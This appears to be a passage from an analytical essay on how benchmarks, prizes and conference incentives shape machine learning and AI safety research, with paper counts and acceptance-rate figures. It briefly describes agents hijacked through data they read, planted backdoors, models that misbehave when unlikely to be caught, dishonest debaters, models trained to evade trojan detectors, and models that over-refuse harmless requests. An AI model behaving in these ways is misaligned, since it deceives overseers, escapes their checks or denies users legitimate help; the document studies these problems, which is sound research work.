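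That choice of setting favours organisations that can afford the hardware, encourages the collection of personal data, and uses a great deal of energy. Dotan and Milli cite an estimate that training one especially large model produced over three times the lifetime carbon emissions of a car. A researcher who ranks methods by accuracy alone gives no weight to these social consequences, perhaps without noticing. Dotan and Milli's argument is philosophical, and they did not measure how often researchers knowingly accepted these consequences in exchange for accuracy.

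Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, focuses more on how a shared score let AI researchers compare work without resolving their long-running and bitter theoretical disputes. The score also reassured funders who no longer trusted the researchers' own judgement. Many researchers resented being scored at first, and one colleague of the linguist Mark Liberman complained that it was "like being in first grade again". Liberman recalled that such people were soon testing their own systems as often as they could, and he compared the cycle of training and testing to an addictive gambling game. If he is right, quick feedback can keep researchers working on a benchmarked problem even when the work brings them little prestige.

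Campolo also suggests that benchmarks keep researchers focused on the present. A researcher aims to beat the latest model and doesn't have to ask where the work is heading. When scores approach their ceiling, researchers usually build a harder benchmark. Campolo offers both ideas as hypotheses in a short commentary, and the evidence for them is mostly historical anecdote.

### Researchers who stayed with their old work

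The shift to deep learning also affected individual careers. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) tracked the ICML and NeurIPS papers, through 2022, of 5,359 researchers who had published at either conference between 2003 and 2012. They used a language model trained on scientific papers to score each researcher's "persistence" each year, meaning how closely their new work resembled their earlier work, from 0 to 100. They then compared persistence with the number of papers each person published and with citation rank, a paper's citation percentile among all papers at the same conference that year.

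In simplified form, their model for citations was

citation rank = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × after + controls + researcher effect + year effect

The variable "after" is 1 from 2013 onwards and 0 before. The controls cover a person's previous results and collaborators. The researcher effect removes lasting differences between people, so the estimate compares the same person's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. β₁ was close to zero and β₂ was −0.177. From 2013 onwards, work that was 10 points closer to a researcher's past work tended to rank 1.77 percentile points lower in citations. The same 10-point difference was associated with about 0.28 more papers a year.

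The citation penalty was near zero until 2015 and had grown to about 2.8 percentile points by 2022. Researchers who had been publishing the most, and those in long-established teams, changed direction the least, perhaps because they had more output to lose by retraining. Researchers who needed a long publication list therefore had a reason to stay where they were, even though moving might have brought them more citations.

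Part of the penalty arose because the field lost interest in older topics. When Bao and colleagues ranked papers only against others on the same topic from the same year, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers who had looked similar before 2013. The more persistent researchers published about 0.84 more papers a year than their matches, but the difference in citation rank was about one point and not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Bao and colleagues do not claim that persistence caused the lower rank.

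The study is indirect evidence about benchmarks, because it did not measure benchmark use. It also counted researchers who applied deep learning to an old problem as having changed direction. It does suggest that the rewards for changing direction were modest and slow to arrive, at least for people who already had a place at the leading conferences. Younger researchers with no earlier line of work to give up may have responded more strongly, but the study did not include them.

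### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks gave researchers a way to settle arguments that had been unresolved for years and opened the field to outsiders. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum recalled that in the symbolic era, a student of one of the leading figures was "in" with DARPA and others were not. A public dataset and score let people show that their method was good without such connections. The field became less open later, when competitive results began to require expensive computing.

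Benchmarks could also change researchers' minds. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) collects the views of several prominent researchers. Andrew Gordon Wilson said that deep learning had carried a stigma, and that without benchmarks such as ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept it. Kyunghyun Cho complained in the same collection that researchers focus far too much on simple problems whose answers are easy to check, because they can test new versions quickly and cheaply. Both may be right, since a benchmark can help an unpopular method while drawing attention away from problems that have no benchmark.

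Moritz Hardt's essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts most of the usual criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they worked anyway. His main evidence is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures do not. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main networks of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Competition on ImageNet therefore seems to have selected methods that were better in general.

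Hardt is less confident about language models. Developers train them on web text, so one model may have seen more material resembling the test than another. Many leaderboards also combine many tasks, and adding a few weak models to such a leaderboard can change the order of the strongest ones. Zachary Lipton, another contributor to the collection, noted that a single benchmark used to attract hundreds of models built specifically for it, whereas developers now test each new general-purpose model on hundreds of benchmarks. One benchmark may therefore have less influence on what researchers do than ImageNet had.

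Researchers can also crowd into one area without a benchmark. Wilson's example of "herd mentality" was generative adversarial networks, a technique that trains two networks against each other to produce realistic images. The 2014 paper that introduced them did not claim to beat existing methods on image quality.

### Ideas that scores may miss

Two position papers at ICML 2026 argue that the field should reward work whose value benchmarks do not easily measure. In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes that researchers state an idea about how a system works, derive a visible "signature" that should appear if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it. In the paper's invented example, the idea is that language models stick more closely to a topic as their prompts get longer. The signature would be that answers resemble the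 prompt more as it lengthens from 10 to 200 tokens (pieces of text). An older type of network, which lacks the mechanism thought to cause the effect, would serve as a control. A small laboratory could run this test, which does not require beating an existing score.

Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledges the worry that researchers could tune such experiments, even unconsciously, until they confirm a favourite theory. He answers that clear predictions and controls can make the experiments as rigorous as benchmarks. That seems reasonable for a careful study, but reviewers would have to judge each design separately, and they can skip much of that work when a paper uses a familiar benchmark.

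Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, worry that benchmarks miss ideas whose value appears only later. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it means a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, the mathematical core of backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors that did not mention neural networks. In the late 1990s, support vector machines looked stronger on the benchmarks of the day, and many researchers turned away from neural networks. A small group kept working on them, and without that work there would have been no neural networks to win later contests.

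A sceptic can reply that all these ideas eventually succeeded, and that nobody can observe the ones that were lost. Lotfi and colleagues concede this. They draw a comparison to conservation, where people protect many species because they cannot know which will be essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but it doesn't show how much a field should sacrifice for it. They propose fairly moderate changes. Conferences could score papers under several systems, such as one that rewards novelty and one that rewards performance, and accept the best from each. They could also choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal merit.

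### What carries over to safety research

Many of the incentives in this history also apply to AI safety. Safety researchers submit to the same conferences, and many depend on companies for access to models and computing power. They presumably like quick feedback as much as anyone else does. These incentives probably pull them somewhat towards safety problems that can be scored automatically.

The evidence is weaker on whether that pull would move researchers between problems. Koch and Peterson measured concentration on one method, much of it within tasks researchers were already studying. Safety also has no equivalent of ImageNet. Campolo observes that benchmarking seems to work best when a research community accepts a single benchmark. Safety researchers disagree about which dangers matter most and have many competing tests, so their field may split into several clusters, each with its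 own measure, rather than become a monoculture.

A narrow focus could do more damage in safety research, however. Lotfi and colleagues argue that researchers had grounds to trust capability benchmarks because, over decades of use, higher scores usually went with more useful systems. No comparable record exists for alignment or interpretability, where people still disagree about what success would mean. If researchers settle on a poor measure early, competition will make them better at the wrong thing. This concern is strongest for questions such as whether a model shares human values, and weaker for whether a filter catches a particular kind of attack, which a tester can check fairly directly.

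Research without benchmarks won't necessarily be more adventurous or more honest. Before 1987, symbolic AI researchers had plenty of freedom, but their rival schools could not settle their disagreements and promised far more than they delivered. Safety research that relies on argument and demonstration could have the same trouble. DARPA's contests also show that a funder can use a benchmark deliberately, since DARPA used them to justify paying for work on a problem that funders had long neglected.

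## Building benchmarks to attract researchers to safety

In 2022 some people in AI safety proposed using benchmarks to promote their field, much as DARPA had done for speech recognition. They openly aimed to change what other researchers worked on, and they explained how they expected benchmarks to do this. Their proposals rest mostly on experience, so they are better evidence of how benchmarks might influence researchers' choices than of how large that influence is.

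### The case for giving safety a score

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and helped create several widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Thomas Woodside helped draft in 2022, Hendrycks argues that "metrics drive the ML field", so anyone who wants to popularise a new subfield must define a metric for it. He adds that turning the metric into a benchmark is crucial for getting researchers' attention.

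Hendrycks and Woodside thought that the share of NeurIPS papers concerning safety should probably be above 30%. By Hendrycks's count, it was about 2% in 2021. Many machine learning researchers then regarded talk of superintelligent AI as science fiction, so they would have been hard to persuade by appealing directly to the danger. A benchmark could recruit people who did not share the worry, provided that better scores reflected useful work.

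They also had a reason to prefer datasets to methods, since new machine learning techniques regularly make older ones irrelevant. Someone who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that would still be useful in 2022, but might have built a dataset that was. This seems right about methods, though benchmarks also become less useful as scores approach the maximum.

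Safety benchmarks might also lead AI companies to compete on safety, because companies want their systems to look impressive and a good safety score could become part of that. A benchmark could interest researchers in China without any political agreement, and it would give auditors and regulators something definite to check. A loose precedent is a safety contest run by a construction employers' association in Finland. More than 70% of building sites took part, and the contest prevented an estimated 4,000 accidents a year. However, the inspectors arrived unannounced, whereas AI developers can prepare for a public benchmark.

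Lack of incentive, more than lack of money, probably kept researchers from building useful safety benchmarks sooner. One rough estimate is that building one takes $30,000 and less than a year's work for two or three people. But few new benchmarks catch on, so a junior researcher who wants recognition does better by competing on an established one. A company also has little reason to publish a test that makes its own models look bad.

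Even supporters conceded that a benchmark will not convince researchers that a problem matters. They expected benchmarks to help most where people already thought a problem was important but had only anecdotes to discuss. The nonprofit Partnership on AI released SafeLife, a benchmark for software agents that learn by trial and error, but it received few submissions and had little influence. If the supporters are right, benchmarks partly follow researchers' interest in a problem, and a new one can increase that interest but rarely creates it.

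### A recipe for a popular benchmark

*Devising ML Metrics* gives detailed advice on making a benchmark that researchers will use. Hendrycks thinks the factors in a benchmark's success multiply together, so one serious weakness can make an otherwise good benchmark fail. If a benchmark had to meet seven independent conditions and had an 80% chance of meeting each, it would have only a 21% chance of success (0.8⁷). Researchers also prefer benchmarks that others already use, which widens the gap between popular benchmarks and the rest.

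Bergstrom and colleagues model a scientist who weighs a prize against what it takes to enter and how difficult the problem is. Most of the recipe can be read as a way to make that tradeoff more favorable for a researcher deciding whether to enter.

The recipe calls for averaging results across categories into a single score, even when the categories differ in kind. Researchers can then report their contribution in one line that readers can remember. Accuracy works better than cross-entropy (a measure of how much probability a model gave to the right answers) because few people know what a cross-entropy of 1.8 means. Accuracy also has a clear floor and ceiling, so researchers can tell whether the best possible score has already been reached. In safety, though, an average can hide the result that matters most. A model that behaves perfectly in nine categories and fails half the time in the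 tenth scores 95%, the same as a model that fails 5% of the time in every category.

**Detectable gains of 1%.** Most research produces small improvements, and a researcher needs to show that they are real. Suppose two methods answer the same n questions, and on a share d of them one method is right and the other wrong. When the methods' scores are close, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

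√(d/n)

If d is 5%, a test of 2,000 questions gives a standard error of half a percentage point. A one-point gain is then twice the standard error, about the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 200 questions, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. The recipe recommends at least a few thousand test examples, which agrees with this calculation.

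A new benchmark should start with low scores, because researchers will assume that little remains to be done if the best systems already score 90%. Designers can lower the scores by removing the tasks that current systems can solve. This leaves room for a series of papers to report progress, but the score no longer indicates how often a system would fail in ordinary use.

Hendrycks advises against benchmarks that rely on human grading, because paying people to judge results is expensive and university researchers may need approval from an ethics board. He also takes a reliance on human judges as a sign that nobody has a well-formed idea of what good performance is. That is often true, but the rule is questionable for safety because scalable oversight researchers are studying the difficulty people have in judging the work.

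A benchmark that uses only one kind of data, such as language, lets researchers use skills they already have. Few researchers are skilled in images, language and reinforcement learning all at once, so a benchmark that needs all three excludes most of the people it might have attracted.

Researchers may give up on a benchmark if they can't work out how to run its code. The packages it depends on also matter, because some company labs ban widely used ones for security reasons.

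The paper that introduces a benchmark should include a simple baseline and a modified method that beats it. Newcomers can then see that progress is possible, and they have a method to build on. This should especially appeal to doctoral students who cannot risk a year without results.

Hendrycks wants benchmarks to be hard to game as well as popular. He recommends drawing on many writers, environments or kinds of attack, so that researchers cannot raise the score by exploiting one quirk. ImageNet's large number of categories made it harder to game, although nobody understood this until about a decade later. He also wants the makers of a benchmark to keep producing good research on it, because reviewers sometimes fail to notice when a method games the test.

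The advice is plausible, and it comes from someone whose benchmarks became popular. But it draws mainly on successes. To learn which conditions matter, researchers would also need to study benchmarks that met all of them and still failed. Most of the conditions also concern whether researchers will use a benchmark, and a benchmark could meet them all while measuring the wrong thing.

### Prizes for safety benchmarks

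The Center for AI Safety also offered prize money. Its early competitions, several of which appear in its *Field Building*, mostly rewarded good results on a task the organisers had already defined. In one, held at NeurIPS in 2022 with $50,000 in prizes, entrants had to detect trojans, hidden behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger.

Later that year the Center began to reward people for defining the tasks. *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* says the field "lacks good benchmarks" and offers $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, up to $500,000 in total. Entrants needed only a short write-up, without a dataset or code. The money came through the Future Fund, a philanthropy backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. The organisers later cancelled the competition, apparently because they lost the funding.

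The successor, SafeBench, opened in March 2024 with money from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, it attracted nearly 100 submissions and awarded $250,000 to eight of them. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems* lists six judging criteria: whether a benchmark clearly assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and whether it was fine-grained, easy to evaluate, suitably difficult and supplied with code. The last four closely resemble the recipe.

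| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill, on 40 professional-level tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether outsiders can hijack AI agents through the data they read, in 629 security tests |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Language models' vulnerability to planted hidden behaviours |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Ability to exploit 40 critical weaknesses in real web software |
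| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether jailbreaks also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for detecting models that misbehave only when unlikely to be caught |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | Models' knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, in over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Ability to find and correct errors in biology laboratory protocols |

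The Center for AI Safety reported that robustness was the most popular category and said it would like more unusual entries, such as Poser and the Situational Awareness Dataset. Those two, which are the closest to research on scheming, together received $40,000, or 16% of the prize money. A prize with these criteria may favour problems that are already easy to score. The entries could also reflect what researchers were working on before the competition began, in which case the criteria had little to do with robustness being the most popular category.

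Cybench is an exception to the recipe. It has only 40 tasks, so each one solved adds 2.5 percentage points to the score, which is too coarse to show a 1% gain. Yet by the time it won, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and the AI company Anthropic had already used it to evaluate advanced models. They wanted to know whether a model was dangerous, and a coarse measure may be enough for that. A higher score also indicates a more capable hacker, so it would be odd to treat it as progress in safety. Cybench's makers can earn prestige when institutions use their test, even if nobody competes to raise the score as a way of improving safety.

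It is unclear how much new work the prize produced. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) reports that the company and ETH Zurich released AgentDojo in 2024 and presented it at a conference before it won. The rules allowed benchmarks published after the competition opened, so the prize might have encouraged the work on AgentDojo or only rewarded it. Finding out would require asking entrants what they would have worked on without the prize, or comparing them with similar researchers who had not heard of the competition.

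Safety benchmarks became more common. By the end of 2024, researchers had published at least 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes benchmarks as the most common response so far to the risks of AI. The 2022 campaign may have contributed, but chatbots reached a mass audience over the same period, which gave companies and governments their own reasons to want safety tests.

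### A government agenda for harder benchmarks

In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and supports safety research, says it would like benchmark designers to turn the conceptual difficulties of alignment into problems that researchers can measure. Its agenda covers control (safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them) and scalable oversight.

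One of UK AISI's proposals concerns debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other so that a less capable judge can find the truth. A dishonest system might win with an argument so convoluted that its honest opponent cannot efficiently point out the mistake. UK AISI wants a dataset of questions on which this strategy would work, so that researchers can develop and compare defences. Another proposal is to build tests in which the judge sees only some of an agent's actions, to simulate the limits of human supervision.

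UK AISI also asks for realistic problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or even do worse. It does so because scores on popular benchmarks tend to rise with model size, as *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found. If larger models have no advantage on a problem, a university group with a good idea can compete with a company that has far more computing power. Such a benchmark might therefore attract academics, even though companies would have no easy way to improve their scores on it.

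Some of these proposals would be hard to carry out under the Center's recipe. UK AISI wants a benchmark for the quality of research advice, where there is often no single verifiable answer. Designers would have to establish which advice was good, probably by using expert judgement or waiting to see what worked. The agenda mostly justifies benchmarks as tools for finding faults in methods and improving them. If researchers respond to it, the usefulness of the benchmarks may attract them more than the prestige of using them.

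### Four safety problems and the recipe

The recipe can also help identify which safety problems are likely to get a popular benchmark. The ratings below are judgments based on the seven conditions, and nobody has tested them against researchers' actual choices.

| Condition | Refusing harmful requests | Honesty | Hidden goals | Theory of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One headline number | Mostly | Partly | If planted | No |
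| 1% gains detectable | Yes | For factual questions | With difficulty | No |
| Low starting score | With jailbreaks | With selected questions | Depends on the test | No |
| No human grading | Yes | Partly | If planted | No |
| One kind of data | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No data |
| Easy code | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Early method that improves the score | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Refusal of harmful requests meets the recipe's criteria most easily. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark* (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a test with 43,090 items and a downloadable tool for running it. That is more than enough items to detect a 1% change, but they were generated from templates, and according to the recipe such data is less varied than its size suggests. Grading can be automatic, and further training on refusals is an obvious early method. Using a single number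 is slightly awkward, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The designer also has to measure refusals of harmless requests, then either report both numbers or decide how to combine them.

Honesty fits less well because it concerns whether a model asserts what it believes, and nobody has an agreed way to identify a model's beliefs. An honesty test may even reward a model that is good at concealing its lies. Truthfulness, or whether a model's statements match the facts, is much easier to score against an answer key. TruthfulQA, a truthfulness benchmark, pursued a low starting score by including some questions because GPT-3 answered them falsely, which makes comparisons with other models unfair to GPT-3's descendants. Companies also ran the test in different ways, so their results were hard to compare.

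Models as developers release them come with no answer key showing whether they have hidden goals. Poser avoids this problem by using 324 pairs of models, each with one that behaves well and one deliberately trained to misbehave when it is unlikely to be caught. Researchers have to tell the two apart using only their internal workings. Guessing within each pair gives 50%, and no human needs to grade the answers. But at an accuracy of 75%, 324 pairs give a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, so small gains are hard to establish. It is also unclear whether a method that detects deliberately trained misbehaviour would detect goals that arose by accident.

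The theory of agency is almost entirely unsuited to benchmarking, because only people can judge its definitions. A benchmark that counted how many open conjectures had been proved would have to assume the definitions that are in dispute.

The filter does not rank the four problems by importance, but it probably does rank them by tractability, so it is hard to tell whether researchers choose refusal because of its benchmarks or because it is easier to work on. Honesty and hidden goals offer a better test. If benchmarks matter, researchers interested in honesty should shift towards studying truthfulness, and more papers on detecting planted goals should appear after testbeds such as Poser are released, even though the underlying problems have become no easier.

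### The objections from theory

People who favoured more theoretical work criticised Hendrycks and Woodside's proposals almost immediately. One critic complained that the approach reduced AI safety to finding good metrics for safe behaviour and implied that machine learning researchers could make significant progress without really changing what they did. The critic argued that researchers also need to understand why their systems work, because some dangers may have nothing to do with what the benchmarks measure.

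Hendrycks and Woodside had said from the start that they meant their approach to complement existing ones. Their wider programme also included improving the incentives and safety culture of AI organisations, so the charge that they reduced safety to metrics is too strong. The critic's stronger point was that plenty of people already did iterative engineering. If theory has far fewer researchers, the next person might contribute more there, for the same reason that Kitcher's planner assigns some chemists to the less promising method.

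The other dispute was over whether Hendrycks and Woodside had dismissed theory too quickly. They had argued that mathematics gives little practical guidance in deep learning, and that computer vision researchers in the 1980s worked for years on geometry without solving the problem. The critic replied that theorists had predicted some failures before anyone saw them in real systems. The critic also argued that theory had lost ground because learning from data produced more capable systems, and safety researchers are not trying to maximise capability. Woodside agreed that a usable theory would offer firmer guarantees, but said theory's poor record in deep learning gave reason to doubt that one would arrive. He accepted that anyone who thought iterative engineering could never make AI safe should work on theory anyway.

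Woodside makes a fair point about benchmarks' record, but the critic is right that success in improving capabilities may not carry over to safety. If a benchmark attracts students who would otherwise have become theorists, benchmarking and theory compete for people, even when their advocates call them complementary.

Another worry was that academics would pursue whatever wins today's competitions, even if it would fail on much more advanced systems. A member of the Center's staff, speaking personally, replied that benchmark designers and funders had to make sure that only relevant work was rewarded, and that if they did, not every researcher would need to care about catastrophic risk. The trojan competition shows how difficult it is to reward only relevant work. A detector for hidden behaviour could be useful, but if developers train a model until the detector finds nothing, the model may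 only learn to evade it. The staff member suggested keeping some detectors out of training as a final check, and conceded that trojans were not yet a good stand-in for deception because their triggers were too easy to find by brute force.

The disagreement may be partly about timing. One reader who had strongly supported the call for safety benchmarks wrote two years later that it is extremely hard to make one whose results hold far beyond the test itself. The reader saw much of the work in interpretability and agent foundations as an attempt to find such a benchmark. If that is right, benchmarks that are easy to build now could delay the ones safety most needs by drawing researchers away from theory.

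## What the main conferences accept as safety research

If benchmarks draw people into safety, or draw safety researchers away from theory, the papers accepted at the large conferences should reflect it. In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. They counted 2,328 papers on AI safety, or 4.2% of the total.

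### Eight years of accepted papers

A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, which the group understood as work on the most advanced models and on misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 areas.

| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
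|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, after both the 2022 campaign for safety benchmarks and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the timing does not favour either explanation. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an independent count by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers far more academic articles, up to the end of 2023. It also found fast growth, with an especially big jump in 2023, though safety remained a very small part of AI research.

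The percentages depend a lot on what the classifier counted as safety. Hendrycks put safety's share of NeurIPS papers at about 2% in 2021, whereas the classification gives 0.7% across the three conferences that year. It found only 114 safety papers from 2019 to 2022. Adversarial examples were already a busy topic then, so it presumably counted much of that work as reliability. Successful ideas can also stop counting as safety. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped to develop, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and many of their authors were just trying to build better chatbots. Some of the growth in safety's share may come from authors describing similar work in different words. A twenty-five-fold rise is too large for wording alone to explain, but the exact multiple deserves little weight.

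### Which areas the papers belong to

The table below lists the main areas, with a rough judgement of whether a program can score success in each, based on how researchers in that area usually test their results.

| Area | Papers | Share of safety papers | Can a program score success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% | Partly |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% | Partly |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% | Yes |
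| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% | Mostly |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% | Mostly |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% | In test settings |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% | Mostly |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% | In staged scenarios |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% | No |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together have 584 papers, a quarter of the total, while scheming and agent foundations together have 61. At first sight, this is roughly what we would expect if benchmarks influence which problems researchers choose.

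Interpretability is the largest area even though its findings are hard to score, so leaderboards were probably not the main attraction for researchers. Mentors, laboratories and funders are more likely explanations. Benchmark prestige also does not easily explain why some areas that are easy to score have few papers. Research on control (safeguards against an uncooperative model) has 9 papers, although researchers can score a safeguard automatically by having one model attack it and counting the successes. Dangerous-capability evaluations have only 55 papers, although nearly all such evaluations produce scores.

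Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Adversarial robustness kept growing, but interpretability grew faster. The whole field had only 114 papers up to 2022, so at least 184 of the 298 on adversarial robustness must have appeared from 2023 onwards. The change therefore can't be explained by researchers simply leaving a heavily benchmarked problem for one without a benchmark. The early lead rests on about a hundred papers over three years, and the change might fall in a different year if the classifier used a different boundary between adversarial robustness and reliability.

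Some of the small areas are new. Papers on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities hardly existed before 2023, and training researchers in a new area takes time. Still, 91% of all the safety papers date from 2024 or later, so an area that took shape in 2023 already existed when most of them were published. Newness probably explains part of the gap between scheming and red-teaming, but it can't explain why agent foundations is small, because that area is older than most of the field.

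A better explanation for the absence of agent foundations is that much safety research never goes to these conferences. It appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, and the researchers who made the classification warned that their figures describe safety's place in mainstream machine learning, not the whole safety field. An area may be absent because its researchers expect reviewers to reject their papers, which would be a sign of the incentives at work, or equally because they have readers elsewhere and don't need the conferences.

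A more basic limitation is that the classification sorts papers by subject and does not record whether a paper introduced a benchmark, reported a score on one, or did neither. The subject alone doesn't show this, because an interpretability paper can be built around a benchmark and a paper on jailbreaks can be purely theoretical.

### Who writes the papers

The same group searched the front pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a tie to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the group could retrieve did (16%). Over the same period, the number of papers without a tie rose from 4 to 804. The 2019 share is based on only nine papers. The group estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting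 for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the organisations that specialise in safety. Hendrycks and Woodside hoped to recruit these researchers. In principle they should respond most to benchmarks, since they presumably hear less of the specialists' arguments about which dangers matter and know well what their own conferences reward. The published totals don't show whether they choose different problems from the specialists. Someone could find out by comparing the areas in which the two sets of authors work, using data the group has released.

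The ranking of organisations depends on how papers are counted. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with safety mentors, led the most papers, with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The rules for naming a leader were looser for organisations that are not companies, which inflates Mila's count in particular. If every paper with at least one affiliated author is counted, the companies come first, with 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

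Of the safety papers, 120 (about 5%) acknowledge Open Philanthropy, 10 the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 the Future of Life Institute. A funder can influence a field without being acknowledged, for example by paying for a training programme, but direct grants from the safety philanthropies cannot account for most of the safety research at these conferences.

### What acceptance rates would add

The number of accepted papers in an area is the number submitted multiplied by the acceptance rate. Suppose two areas each have 30 accepted papers, one from 60 submissions and the other from 300. Few researchers submitted papers in the first area, while many did in the second and reviewers rejected nine out of ten. Only the first case would be evidence about which problems researchers choose, at least until rejections led researchers in the second area to move to other areas.

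*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough figures on acceptance by topic. It covers 50,289 submissions to ICLR from 2021 to 2026, sorted by content. The overall acceptance rate was 30.4%. Among the 146 topics with enough papers, rates ranged from 18.3% for recognition to 46.0% for radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes.

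That range of acceptance rates is too narrow to explain the differences between safety areas. Red-teaming has 8.4 times as many accepted papers as scheming. If red-teaming had the highest acceptance rate Xu and colleagues found and scheming had the lowest, the accepted papers would imply about 620 submissions on red-teaming and 190 on scheming, still more than three to one. If the rates were equal, the ratio of submissions would be 8.4. So most of the difference probably arises before review, in what researchers decide to work on and where they submit it. This estimate assumes that acceptance rates for small areas fall within the range for larger topics, which they may not.

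Xu and colleagues also found that topic helped predict acceptance among papers with the same average reviewer score. At a score of about 5 in 2026, the typical gap between two topics was 6.2 percentage points. They caution that this does not prove unfairness, because reviewers in different areas may use the scale differently, and the senior researchers who make the decisions may know things the scores leave out.

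Ten new, fast-growing topics, such as test-time scaling (giving a model more computation while it answers), had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026, compared with 27.5% and 24.6% for ten established topics that had stopped growing. Xu and colleagues picked the first group for its growth, which early acceptances may have caused. But if reviewers do favour new topics, young safety areas such as scheming should benefit, whether or not they have a benchmark.

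Acceptance rates for the safety areas are harder to find. Among the fast-growing topics, the closest to safety is reducing hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its acceptance rate fell from 41.0% in 2025 to 28.7% in 2026, almost exactly the conference average, as submissions nearly tripled. An older analysis of ICLR, *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021), is more suggestive. It grouped submissions into clusters and found the highest acceptance rate, 53.33%, for "black-box" adversarial attacks, in which the attacker can't see inside the model. Results on this safety topic are easy to score. But this is only one cluster, and it may be small, since 8 acceptances out of 15 would give the same rate. ICLR publishes its submissions and decisions, so anyone could apply the 2026 classification to the rejected papers and calculate the safety areas' acceptance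 rates at that conference.

### A track for benchmarks

Conferences can also reward benchmarks directly by giving them their own track. NeurIPS created its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 because such work often did not fit the usual format of a paper about a new algorithm. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, who ran the track in 2025, wrote in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that they wanted valuable datasets to get the recognition they deserve in a field where new algorithms take most of the attention. Accepted papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers (NeurIPS, 2026), so a benchmark paper counts on a CV like any other NeurIPS paper.

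Researchers responded quickly. The track received 987 submissions in 2023, according to *NeurIPS 2025 Official Sharing* (root, 2025), a CSPaper forum user's summary of the organisers' reports. Submissions rose to 1,820 in 2024, then by only 10% to 1,995 in 2025. *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) credits the track with a pivotal part in raising the profile of datasets and benchmarks, though the chairs are hardly neutral judges. The track was not an easy route into the conference, as it accepted 25.3% of submissions in 2024, about the same as the main track's rate in 2025.

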